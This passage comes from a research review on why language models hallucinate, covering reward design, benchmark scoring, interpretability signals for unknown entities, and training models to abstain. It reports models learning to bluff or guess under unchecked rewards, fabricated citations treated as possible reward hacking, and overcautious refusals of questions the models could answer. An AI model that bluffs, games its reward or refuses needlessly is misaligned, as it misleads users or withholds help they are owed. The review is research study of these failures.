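Here r is the score and s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. A response that scores 1 above the recent average gains 0.8 by stating 90% confidence, and one that scores 1 below it loses 0.8. On a set of common-sense questions that Llama-3-8B answered directly, this reduced the gap from 17 points under standard RLHF to 5, at about the same accuracy. But r still comes from a reward model that lacks information about obscure birthdays. If a wrong date appears in a well-written response, the formula could reward the model for stating high confidence in it.

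### Preferences that follow the facts

If judges who ignore truth cause these errors, the same kind of training should reduce them when the preferred response is the true one. Chaduvula and colleagues tested this with a modified version of DPO. They started with about 80,000 comparisons made by human and AI judges, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini label each response as factual or hallucinated. They also had a language model rewrite correct answers to include two or three subtle errors. After balancing the kinds of pairs, they had 45,000.

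The researchers first swapped the labels in every pair where the preferred response was hallucinated and the rejected one was factual. After the swap, the preferred response was factual and the rejected one hallucinated in 20,000 pairs. Both responses were factual in another 15,000 pairs, and both were hallucinated in 10,000.

The other change gives the first group more weight:

loss = −ln σ(β × (m − λ × Δh))

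- **m** is the difference between the two log-ratios in the DPO loss.
- **Δh** is 1 if the preferred response is factual and the rejected one is hallucinated, and 0 otherwise.
- **λ** is the size of the extra margin, set to 100 in the main experiment.

In standard DPO, each comparison's gradient is scaled by σ(−βm), which starts at 0.5 and shrinks as the model separates the two responses. Adding the margin changes this factor to σ(β(λ − m)). If β is 0.1, the new factor starts at almost 1 and stays there until m gets close to 100. The true-against-false pairs therefore get about twice the weight of the others at the start, and keep most of it long after the others' weight has faded.

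Chaduvula and colleagues applied both versions of DPO to seven models that had already been post-trained. GPT-4o-mini scored each model's responses to held-out prompts for factuality from 0 to 10. The table shows hallucination rates, defined here as the share of all responses that scored below 5.

| Model | Before | Standard DPO | Modified DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 0.8% |
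| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | 8.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 15.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.2% | 40.0% | 30.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 6.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 9.8% | 14.2% | 11.6% |

Standard DPO raised the rate in five models and lowered it in two. Every rate is a multiple of 0.2%, which suggests a test of 500 prompts. With that many, a change of 1 or 2 points could easily be chance, so some of the increases don't mean much. Even the increases for Qwen2-7B and Gemma-2-2B are only a little larger than chance would usually produce, while the 12-point fall for Qwen3-8B is much less likely to be chance. Modified DPO beat standard DPO in every model, but left Gemma-2-2B slightly worse than before.

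In the most informative test, Chaduvula and colleagues swapped the labels without adding the margin. Standard DPO produced fewer hallucinations with the corrected labels in all five models where they tried this. Qwen2-7B's rate fell from 23.8% to 17.6%, just below its starting rate, and Qwen2.5-14B's fell from 8.0% to 3.6%. Because the loss function was the same and only the choice of preferred response changed, this is good evidence that the content of the judgements matters. However, the balanced dataset may contain more misordered pairs than ordinary preference data.

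GPT-4o-mini both labelled the training data and graded the results, so the models could have learned to score higher without becoming more accurate. Its scores had a correlation of 0.8 with human ratings on a sample, but they didn't depend only on accuracy. One response got 1 out of 10 for factuality because it complied with a request to bypass an agency's encryption, while a refusal got 9. Some of the improvement may therefore come from refusing harmful requests.

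Two other tests show more modest effects. On TruthfulQA, which has fixed correct answers, Qwen2.5-14B chose the right option 50.0% of the time before training, 47.2% after standard DPO and 58.5% after modified DPO. On AlpacaEval, a set of 805 general prompts also graded by GPT-4o-mini, standard DPO raised the hallucination rate in six of the seven models. Modified DPO brought only four models below their starting rates, by at most 2 points, though most of those rates were already low.

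Chaduvula and colleagues did not test rare facts separately, and their method may not help much with them. They instructed GPT-4o-mini to mark any unverifiable claim as hallucinated. If it can't verify a person's birthday, it will probably mark both the true date and a false one as hallucinated. Δh is then 0, and the loss reverts to the original judges' preference. The instructions also counted vague or incomplete responses as hallucinated, which may well include "I don't know".

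Other methods also build factuality into the reward. According to Chaduvula and colleagues, FactTune (Tian and colleagues, 2024) ranks responses by factuality and penalises the false ones, while FLAME uses separate rewards for factuality and for following instructions. The conservative reward model of Kang and colleagues worked mostly by making the language model leave out false claims, which a judge can encourage without teaching the model anything new.

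### Answers that a program can check

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program replaces the judge. For example, it checks the model's answer to a mathematics problem against the known solution, so a confident tone doesn't affect the reward. The usual reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including an abstention, so even a poor guess has a higher expected reward than abstaining.

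Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured how reinforcement fine-tuning affects models' responses to questions that have no answer. They trained four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition problems. For some of their tests, they used OpenAI's o3-mini to make problems unanswerable, for example by deleting a necessary number. Every prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model did not know the answer.

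Refusal rates fell in all four models. On one set of unanswerable word problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's rate fell from 30% to 8%. SelfAware includes unanswerable questions outside mathematics, such as where all aliens are located. The trained models refused to answer these between 1% and 16% of the time.

*AbstentionBench* (2025) compared successive versions of Tülu, an open model family, and also traced a loss of abstention to the RLVR stage. The effect can persist through further training. In *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026), models were less likely to choose "None of the above" after reinforcement learning had reinforced one of their own false statements, and they remembered the statement about as well after another pass through the data. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) describes a related effect in a study by Yin and colleagues, where training on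 mathematics alone led models to make more errors with software tools when they should have abstained.

There is also evidence that this training can improve factual answers. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) compared reasoning models with versions without reasoning training. All four models trained with SFT and then reinforcement learning became more accurate on SimpleQA and TriviaQA, while models that had only one of those stages tended to become less accurate. But *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) compared pairs such as DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 and found much more hallucination in the reasoning models on three tests. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) treats the effect of the full two-stage process as unresolved.

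Studies may disagree partly because they use different measures. If training takes a model from 40% correct answers, 20% wrong answers and 40% abstentions to 45% correct, 50% wrong and 5% abstentions, its accuracy improves but its error rate more than doubles. A study that reports only accuracy would miss the increase in errors.

The comparisons also involve finished models, and *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026), another survey, points out that the training data, rewards and optimisation method all change together. It recommends starting from one model and varying only the reward. Shi and colleagues came closer to this by measuring the same models before and after training, but most of their test questions were missing information. A question about an obscure birthday, by contrast, is complete, and the model has to recognise that it doesn't know the answer.

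Shi and colleagues largely reversed the effect by replacing 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarding "I don't know" on those. In three of the four models, refusal rates on the three unanswerable test sets rose to between 70% and 99%. The smallest model improved much less. Accuracy on answerable mathematics mostly fell by 5 points or less, though it fell by up to 10 points on a set of only 40 problems.

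Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's refusal rate on SelfAware rose from 9% to 99%. Shi and colleagues take this as a sign that models had learned to recognise the limits of their knowledge. However, all the answerable questions in their tests were mathematical. A model that refused every question outside mathematics would also have scored close to 100%, so the result cannot show whether the model would still answer an ordinary factual question. Other studies reward models for abstaining when they are unsure, and *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports fewer wrong answers without a severe loss of performance.

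Rewarding only correct answers encourages models to answer, but it doesn't directly encourage them to sound certain. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) classes this reward as biased towards neither overconfidence nor underconfidence, because the score doesn't depend on the model's stated confidence. This reward also doesn't correct a model that is already overconfident.

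### What decides the direction

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, derive a condition for when training leads a model to bluff. In one of their tasks, the model examines a computer program and either calls it correct or calls it buggy and gives an input that makes it fail. The reward pays an amount b for "correct" without checking, and an amount r for "buggy" if the failing input works. On a buggy program, calling it correct is therefore a bluff that always earns b. If the model finds a working input with probability p, an honest attempt earns p × r on average. The simplest prediction is that honesty survives when:

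p × r ÷ b > 1

One of their code models started with p = 0.735. If r is 1, a reward of 0.5 for the unchecked answer gives a ratio of 1.47, and the model should stay honest. A reward of 0.8 lowers the ratio to 0.92, and the model should learn to bluff.

They tested this on small models in seven conditions, including logic puzzles, code and school mathematics. No run with a ratio above 1 ended in near-total bluffing. At ratios slightly below 1, the outcome depended on whether the model got better at honest attempts before it stopped making them. In four runs on logic puzzles at a ratio of 0.95, honesty fell and then recovered to between 68% and 85%. When they instead rewarded honest verdicts at random, with the same average reward at the start, honesty collapsed in all four runs because better attempts no longer brought more reward.

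Rewarding the honest verdict too heavily also caused errors. At a ratio of 3, both code models called about half of the correct programs buggy. In the mathematics task, "I don't know" earned its reward without being checked, so a large enough reward made the model stop attempting problems it could often solve. The direction of the effect depended on which response earned the unchecked reward.

How judges treat errors and doubt helps explain the mixed evidence on preference training. Training rewards an invented date if judges accept plausible dates without checking them and mark down doubt, but it rewards caution if they penalise errors heavily. Badhe and colleagues cite work in which RLHF made models hedge or abstain on obscure questions, and DPO made OLMo refuse far more requests for biographies.

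Rare facts are a harder case than buggy programs. With practice, a model can get better at finding inputs that make a program fail, but it cannot work out a birthday it never learned. The honest response is to abstain, so training has to reward abstaining more than giving an unsupported date. This requires detecting when a date is unsupported, which human judges, AI judges and reward models often cannot do for rare facts.

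## Do the tests used to compare models reward guessing?

Developers often choose between versions of a model by their scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Public leaderboards rank finished models the same way. Most popular benchmarks give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong answer or "I don't know". In their 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues argue that this scoring is one reason hallucinations survive post-training. Developers who keep the highest-scoring version will tend to keep one that guesses.

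### Why guessing scores higher

Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, each about the birthday of a different person who doesn't appear in the models' training data. A model that always answers with a date will get about 3 right and 997 wrong, while one that always answers "I don't know" will get none right and none wrong. Accuracy is the share of questions answered correctly, so a wrong answer lowers it no more than "I don't know" does, and the guessing model ranks higher.

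Kalai and colleagues prove that when wrong answers and abstentions both score zero, some guess always has a higher expected score than abstaining. This holds for any question with a finite number of possible answers, at least one of which earns the point, because whatever the model believes, at least one answer must have some chance of being correct. Web search does not change the result, because guessing still has the higher expected score when the search fails to settle the question.

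The proof does not depend on how much a guess gains, but the gain varies widely between questions. A blind guess is worth a quarter of a point on a four-option question and about 1/365 of a point on a birthday question. Astral Codex Ten's *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations* compares this with school exams, where its author guessed on multiple-choice questions but left short-answer questions blank because a tiny chance of a point wasn't worth looking foolish. A model has no embarrassment to stop it from guessing on such questions.

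Even so, choosing models by accuracy would put little direct pressure on them to invent birthdays. If every question on a test asked for a birthday the model didn't know, guessing would raise the score by only 0.27 percentage points, and two training runs might easily differ by more than that by chance. The pressure is much stronger when the model has partial knowledge and a guess is right 20% or 40% of the time. A habit of answering learned on those questions could then spread to birthdays, much as a confident style can.

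### What popular benchmarks count

Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks drawn from four leaderboards. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know":

- **Multiple-choice or short-answer tests:** GPQA, MMLU-Pro, BIG-Bench Hard, MuSR and Humanity's Last Exam.
- **Mathematics:** Omni-MATH and the hardest level of MATH.
- **Programming:** SWE-bench, which checks whether a change to a program passes its tests.
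- **Following instructions:** IFEval.

The exception was WildBench, in which a language model grades responses to real user requests from 1 to 10. Under its instructions, responses that don't meaningfully help the user score 3 or 4, while fair responses with problems such as hallucinations score 5 or 6. An abstention could therefore score lower than a response with invented facts.

Some of the other tests are graded by language models. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that these judges tend to favour longer responses and often miss subtle factual errors. A wrong guess can therefore earn the point, which further encourages guessing.

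Humanity's Last Exam also reports calibration error, but Kalai and colleagues point out that a model would have zero calibration error if it answered every question wrongly with 0% confidence.

The survey is small, and its authors chose the leaderboards, which they accessed in June 2025. But the scoring rules are public, so anyone can check the result. A larger limitation for rare facts is that most of the ten benchmarks test reasoning, mathematics, programming or instruction following. The survey shows that all-or-nothing scoring is common, but few of the benchmark questions resemble a request for an obscure person's birthday.

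SimpleQA's questions are closer to that case, and its grader records abstentions separately from errors. According to Kalai and colleagues, people still often report plain accuracy as the main result, although SimpleQA's creators did not intend this. On accuracy alone, o4-mini narrowly beats GPT-5-mini (listed as gpt-5-thinking-mini in OpenAI's table), even though o4-mini has a much higher error rate.

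### Making errors cost points

The standard remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers. Some school and university entrance exams have long done this. Kalai and colleagues mention India's JEE, NEET and GATE and earlier versions of the American SAT. C. K. Chow analysed the trade-off between errors and abstentions in 1970.

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L. A model whose answer has probability p of being right earns this much on average by giving it:

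p − L × (1 − p)

This is above zero when p is greater than the threshold:

t = L/(1 + L)

The table applies the rule to a model that is 60% sure of its answer.

| Penalty for an error (L) | Threshold (t) | Average score for answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain accuracy) | 0% | 0.6 | Answer |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 | Answer |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 | Abstain |

The 60% threshold in Kang and colleagues' training experiment follows from the same rule, because their penalty was 1.5 times the reward.

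A test can also reward abstentions directly. If a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0.75 and a wrong answer 0, the model that is 60% sure has an expected score of 0.6 if it answers and 0.75 if it abstains. The confidence threshold for answering is again 75%, because these scores are the ones from the test with a penalty of 3, plus 3 and divided by 4.

No single penalty for wrong answers suits every question. Kalai and colleagues note that inventing a meaning for an acronym does less harm than misstating how many people a lift can carry. If the test doesn't state its penalty, whether a cautious or a bolder model scores better will depend on the penalty used, even if both have learned the same facts.

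### Telling the model the rules

Kalai and colleagues propose "open rubric" questions, which include the scoring rule in the prompt. A question might end with the rule that a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3 and "I don't know" earns 0. If the penalty is zero, the prompt includes an instruction to make a best guess. They also want the makers of established benchmarks to add such rules to their questions, because a separate hallucination test has little influence alongside a large number of accuracy scores.

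An ideal model would answer exactly when its chance of being right exceeds the stated threshold. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration in the 2025 version of their paper. It doesn't require the model to state a percentage. A tester can check for it by asking the same questions at several thresholds and seeing how the numbers of right and wrong answers change.

A rerun of SimpleQA shows how much the instruction matters. Kalai and colleagues first gave both OpenAI models the questions without a scoring rule. They then told the models that only correct answers earn credit, so they should guess if unsure.

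| Model and prompt | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, no rule | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, no rule | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

When the models can decline to answer, o4-mini is more accurate. When both guess, GPT-5-mini has a slight but statistically significant lead. The original accuracy gap therefore reflected o4-mini's greater willingness to guess, not greater knowledge.

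The results also suggest that GPT-5-mini mostly abstained on questions it would have got wrong. When told to guess, it attempted about another 62% of the questions, but its accuracy rose by only 5.8 percentage points. If its accuracy on the questions it had already answered stayed about the same, it was right on roughly 9% of those it had previously declined, compared with 43% of those it had chosen to answer.

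### The experiment on four models

The main experiment asks which scoring rules would encourage a developer to adopt a method that reduces hallucination. Kalai and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. (The instructions for rerunning it, *Reproducing the experiments for the paper "Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivises hallucinations"*, list GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-5.)

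The method was a consistency check. The model answered each question twice, then judged whether its two responses agreed. If they did, the first became the final answer. Otherwise, the final answer was "I don't know".

The table shows results without the check, then with it. Each figure is an average per question. The share of wrong answers is inferred by subtracting the score at penalty 1 from accuracy.

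| Model | Accuracy, no rule in prompt | Wrong answers, no rule in prompt | Score at penalty 1, no rule in prompt | Score at penalty 1, rule in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.28 → 0.09 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.44 → 0.14 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.47 → 0.15 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.30 → 0.20 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

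The check removed about two-thirds of the wrong answers from three of the models and one-third from Claude Opus 4.5. It also removed some correct answers, which lowered accuracy in all four models, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check.

With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, the check improved every score, whether or not the prompt stated the rule. The improvement therefore depends mostly on the penalty. For Gemini 3 Pro, the check removed 10 correct answers and 19 wrong ones per 100 questions, so it would raise the score at any penalty above about 0.53. For the other three models, an even smaller penalty would be enough.

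Even without the check, stating the rule raised all four scores at penalty 1, by 0.20 for Grok 4 and 0.03 for Gemini 3 Pro. The models evidently took some account of the penalty for an error.

Kalai and colleagues also report that the check improved open-rubric scores by 0.01 to 0.02 when the penalty was zero. But at that penalty they used a different procedure, in which the model picked the better of its two responses and never abstained. This shows that picking between two answers can raise accuracy slightly. An open rubric with no penalty still measures plain accuracy and gives no credit for admitting uncertainty.

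At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, although the penalty was stated in the prompt. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means fewer than 75% of the attempted answers were correct. A model that answered only when it was more than 75% likely to be right would do better, so these models were overconfident. In all cases but one, they abstained more as the threshold rose, but not enough.

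With a large penalty for wrong answers, all four models score below zero, so a program that replied "I don't know" to everything would score zero and outrank them. In IBM's *The hidden incentives driving AI hallucinations*, Kate Soule, who manages the company's Granite models, says that a model that always abstains is of little use. A leaderboard would need several penalties, including small ones, to distinguish a cautious model from one that never answers.

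### Do leaderboards steer training?

The experiment shows which choice a score would favour, but not whether developers make that choice. Kalai and colleagues write that developers effectively optimise benchmark scores when they select data, model designs and training methods. Their evidence is mostly that developers publish the scores. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, includes GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. In OpenAI's companion post, Kalai and colleagues are more careful about causes and write that evaluations "do not directly cause" hallucinations.

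OpenAI's release of GPT-5-mini is also evidence that developers don't always put accuracy scores first. OpenAI released the model even though it scored slightly lower on SimpleQA than the older o4-mini, and published the error rates that explained why. A company may accept a score a point or two lower on one benchmark if users dislike invented answers, but it might be less willing to do so on a dozen benchmarks at once.

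A direct test would select models from the same set of training runs in two ways, by plain accuracy and by a penalised score, and then compare how often the selected models hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues did not run this test, but added the consistency check to finished models. The theory and the experiment establish an incentive, but its effect on the models people use remains uncertain.

Training can also reward guessing directly. Astral Codex Ten attributes guessing to training itself, and Chris Hay, an engineer at IBM, blames both reinforcement learning and outside benchmarks. In experiments by Shi and colleagues, rewarding only correct answers made models abstain less, which supports the point about reinforcement learning. If developers used such rewards regardless of public leaderboards, models would still learn to guess, and changing the leaderboards would help only if developers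 also changed the rewards.

Pressure to score well on benchmarks could explain some of the differences in how often models hallucinate, but the evidence is thin. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* notes that some Chinese open models did badly on a hallucination test despite strong results elsewhere, and raises the suspicion that their developers had optimised for benchmark scores. Weak factual knowledge could produce the same pattern.

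Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, tried to separate incentives from lack of knowledge as causes of fake citations. Twelve open-weights models, from base models to fully post-trained ones, answered 900 questions about court cases, scientific papers and medical research. Some questions asked for well-known sources, others for real but little-cited ones, and the rest for sources that don't exist. Post-trained models invented citations more often than base models (56.7% compared with 4.8%).

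Asking for citations also raised the rate of invention in post-trained models but lowered it in the three base models, a difference of 47.8 percentage points between the two effects. With three more models in the sample, the difference was 41.5 points. A control prompt that asked only for a longer answer had a smaller effect, so length alone does not explain the result.

This is what we would expect if training had rewarded answers that look well sourced. But Naboulsi also predicted that post-training would increase invention most where the temptation was greatest, and it did not. The sample may have been too small to detect that pattern. A simpler explanation is that post-trained models follow instructions, so they produce citations when a prompt asks for them. Naboulsi concludes that only an experiment that changes the reward during training could settle the question. The study didn't vary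 how benchmarks score answers, so it is more relevant to rewards for looking accurate than to leaderboards.

### What about users who state no penalty?

Kalai and colleagues concede that tests without a stated scoring rule are closer to real use, because few people tell a chatbot that it will lose 3 points for a wrong answer. They hope that a model that can tell an exam from an ordinary question will guess only in exams, as people do.

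Open-rubric scores alone cannot show how a model behaves when the prompt states no threshold. Two models could respond perfectly to every stated threshold but behave differently without one. One might answer only when it is at least 75% sure, while the other always answers. Their open-rubric scores would be identical, but the second would give its users many more false answers. A model's behavior can change greatly depending on whether the prompt states a rule. GPT-5-mini declined 63% of the questions when given no rule and under 2% when told to guess.

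A test of ordinary behaviour therefore has to penalise errors without stating the rule in the prompt. The test's designer again has to choose a penalty, and the right one depends on what the user wants the answer for. A developer could instead put a default threshold in the system message, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation. Kalai and colleagues mention the system message as a place to state a threshold in tests. A threshold placed there might carry over better to conversations with users, but their experiment did not test this.

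The scoring also classes each response as right, wrong or an abstention. A biography contains many claims, and it may be best to leave out an unknown birthday. A response such as "probably 1843, but I'm not certain" fits none of these categories. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme is deliberately simple and that tests should eventually account for hedged answers.

### Critics and early adopters

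Abbott objects in *"Why language models hallucinate" — according to OpenAI* that language models learn to produce fluent text, so no one should expect them to separate true statements from false ones. He adds that penalising errors is inconsistent with the goal of producing fluent text. This is a fair description of pretraining, but it fits post-training less well. Developers already reward correct answers in post-training, and several experiments have changed how often models abstain by changing the reward.

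Changing pretraining would be harder. Santosh Vempala, who wrote the paper with Kalai and two others, told IBM that penalising "I don't know" less than other wrong predictions during pretraining might have undesirable side effects. In a talk on the paper, he suggested penalising errors more than "I don't know" during post-training instead.

Storchan (2026), in *IA : le modèle économique de ChatGPT repose sur ses hallucinations*, reads OpenAI's post as an attempt to present language models as working aids that rely on tools such as search, not as substitutes for encyclopedias. On this reading, new scoring rules would also require companies to revise the promises that drove AI's growth. He takes the post to mean that hallucinations are inherent in the statistical design of these models, although Kalai and colleagues write in the post that hallucinations are not inevitable.

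Three of the paper's four authors work or used to work for OpenAI, and they place part of the responsibility for hallucinations on the makers of benchmarks. Their affiliation does not affect the proof or the survey, which others can check, but it is a reason to want independent evidence for the most important claim, that leaderboards shape how developers train their models.

Some developers have begun to report scores that penalise wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, which includes a "net score" that adds 1 point for each correct answer and subtracts 1 for each wrong one. This sets the confidence threshold for answering at 50%, which they consider arguably better than zero, although not right for every use. The net score applies the penalty during grading, and an open-rubric version would also state it in the prompt.

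The choice of score can change how models rank. In the four-model experiment, with no rule in the prompt and no consistency check, Claude Opus 4.5 was last by accuracy but second by net score, narrowly ahead of GPT-5 and Grok 4. Developers therefore have a reason to choose the penalty that favors their own models. Reporting results at several stated penalties would make this harder.

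## Can a model detect that it does not know, and be trained to say so?

A penalty for wrong answers helps only if a model can tell which of its answers are likely to be wrong. GPT-5-mini evidently can to some extent, because it did far worse on the SimpleQA questions it had first declined than on those it had chosen to answer. Kadavath and colleagues (2022) had looked for this ability in earlier models. According to *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025), they asked a model whether an answer was true or false and used the probability of "true" as a measure of its confidence. They concluded, as the title of their paper puts it, that *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*.

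A test like this shows that a model's output carries some information about its accuracy, but not where that information comes from. More recently, researchers have looked for the source inside the network.

### Signals for familiar and unfamiliar names

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked Google's Gemma 2 models questions about basketball players, films, cities and songs, drawn from Wikidata. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got every fact wrong. They discarded the rest.

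A sparse autoencoder is a separate small network that takes the model's internal state at a token, the list of numbers that represents it at one layer, and rewrites it as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + b

Here x is the internal state, each d is a direction, each a is how active that direction is, and b is a constant. Most of the a's are zero for any one token.

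Ferrando and colleagues counted how often each direction was active on the last token of known and unknown names. They kept the directions that best separated the two groups across all four types of name, since a direction that worked only for films might be detecting something else about films. The best ones were in the middle layers. One was active on names such as Michael Jordan and *12 Angry Men*, and another on altered names such as Michael Joordan and *20 Angry Men*. As expected, the "unknown" directions were also more active on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended.

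A direction could be active on unknown names without having any effect on the response. To test this, the researchers asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B 100 questions about unknown names and changed its internal state as it read them:

x_new = x + α × d

They made this change at the last token of the name and at the tokens that close the prompt, with α set to about twice the length of x. Adding the "unknown" direction made the model refuse almost every question. Adding the "known" direction reduced refusals slightly, and in one example it made the model invent a fact about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who doesn't exist. When they instead altered the weights so that no part of the model could write to the "unknown" direction, refusals fell sharply. These are very large changes to the internal state, and the effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

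The autoencoders learned their directions from the base model, but those directions controlled refusals in the chat model. So pretraining had already produced the signal, and fine-tuning seems to have connected it to refusing. This would explain why training a model to answer "I don't know" to the right questions also changes its responses to new ones. The model would already have a signal for names it lacks facts about, and would only have to learn what to say when that signal is active.

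The signal also affects some attention heads, parts of the network that copy facts about a name to the end of the prompt, where the model begins its answer. These heads attended more to known names than to unknown ones, and adding the "unknown" direction reduced their attention even to known names. A rare name that triggers the signal by mistake might therefore make a stored fact harder to recall, although Ferrando and colleagues did not test this.

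The model does not reliably report the signal. When asked whether it was sure it knew a particular player or film, Gemma 2 2B favoured "yes" even for unknown names.

### Refusal as the default

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how a similar signal leads to a refusal in the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model replied with an apology and said it could find no record of him. Given "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" as plain text to continue, it wrote "Pickleball".

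They explain the difference with a circuit, a set of connected features inside the model:

1. The format of a conversation between a user and an assistant activates "can't answer" features, whatever the question.
2. An unfamiliar name leaves "unknown name" features active, which strengthens the "can't answer" features.
3. A familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, activates "known answer" features. These suppress the other two groups, and the model answers.

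Increasing the "known answer" features on the Batkin question made the model name a seemingly random sport, including chess. Reducing them on the Jordan question sometimes made it reply with a word like "Hypothetical". But activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make it refuse the Jordan question. Most of the interventions also had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity, so the researchers think they have found only part of the mechanism.

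### Half-familiar names

This circuit can fail when a model recognises a name but lacks the requested fact. The Anthropic researchers asked Claude to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. When they asked the same question about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, it said it could not confidently name one.

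On the Karpathy question, some of the "known answer" features were active, though less so than for Michael Jordan, and they suppressed the "can't answer" features. When the researchers reduced this activity far enough, Claude refused to answer. The model had apparently treated a familiar name as evidence that it had the answer.

This is a more specific explanation for invented references than a poor model or a rare title. The author's name is familiar enough to switch off the model's refusal, and the model then produces a title that suits the author's field. This could also help explain why the confident errors that Huang and colleagues counted peaked among subjects who were neither famous nor completely obscure. However, the Karpathy case is a single example from one model, and Ferrando and colleagues left half-known names out of their data, so neither study shows how often a half-known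 name causes an error.

A signal about the whole question would be more useful than one about the name. Ferrando and colleagues looked for such a signal at the end of the prompt in an older Gemma chat model with 2 billion parameters. After removing refusals, they compared right answers with wrong ones. The direction that best separated the two was also active on ordinary text about undisclosed or unknown information, such as a fire whose cause was still under investigation.

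The score's AUROC, a measure of how well it separates right answers from wrong ones, was 73%. For one right and one wrong answer picked at random, the score ranks them correctly 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. If the scores for right and wrong answers followed two bell curves of equal width, an abstention cut-off that removed half of the wrong answers would also remove about 19% of the right ones, and one that removed 90% of the wrong answers would remove about 66% of the right ones.

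### Training models to abstain

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared their method with R-Tuning, a version of the "I don't know" relabelling described earlier. For R-Tuning, they relabelled the training questions that the model never answered correctly in 256 attempts.

Their own method uses reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. The model answers each question several times, and training makes the responses that score above the group's average more likely. Suppose one response is right, five are wrong and two are abstentions. The average is −0.5, so training encourages abstaining. If five are right, one is wrong and two are abstentions, the average is 0.5, so training discourages abstaining. An abstention scores above average exactly when wrong answers outnumber right ones, so the model's success rate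 on each question determines whether it learns to answer or abstain. Unlike fixed labels, this adjusts as the model improves.

Wei and colleagues trained models on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three other sets. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct before and after training, when it answered without documents to consult. Each figure is a share of all questions, and the abstention share is inferred from the other two shares.

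| Test set | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRAG | 40.1% → 38.7% | 44.5% → 16.3% | 15.4% → 45.0% |
| Natural Questions | 43.9% → 43.8% | 49.2% → 30.9% | 6.9% → 25.3% |
| HotpotQA | 34.0% → 33.2% | 53.9% → 18.9% | 12.1% → 47.9% |
| MuSiQue | 10.5% → 8.2% | 64.7% → 16.0% | 24.8% → 75.8% |

On average, wrong answers fell from 53.1% to 20.5%, while right answers fell by only about 1 percentage point. Both drops were larger for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, whose wrong answers fell from 61.4% to 12.9% and right answers from 22.7% to 18.6%.

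Neither model gave more right answers after training, so the improvement did not come from new knowledge. The models lacked the answers to most of these questions before and after training, but afterwards they usually said so. Lack of knowledge alone therefore cannot explain the errors that training removed. It also cannot fully explain the errors in other models, unless those models have no usable signal that they don't know an answer or their training has already made full use of it.

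### The cost in needless refusals

Comparing the models before and after training understates how many right answers are lost to abstaining, because the training could also have made their answers better. A fairer comparison is with a model that Wei and colleagues trained on the same questions with a reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, including an abstention. The Llama version of this model stopped abstaining and averaged 36.7% right and 63.3% wrong across the four sets.

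On average, the model with the three-level reward answered 31.0% of questions correctly and 20.5% incorrectly, and abstained on 48.5%. If the two models would otherwise have answered the same questions correctly, about one in eight abstentions was on a question it could have got right. On MuSiQue, where each question requires several facts, abstaining halved the share of correct answers, from 16.4% to 8.2%.

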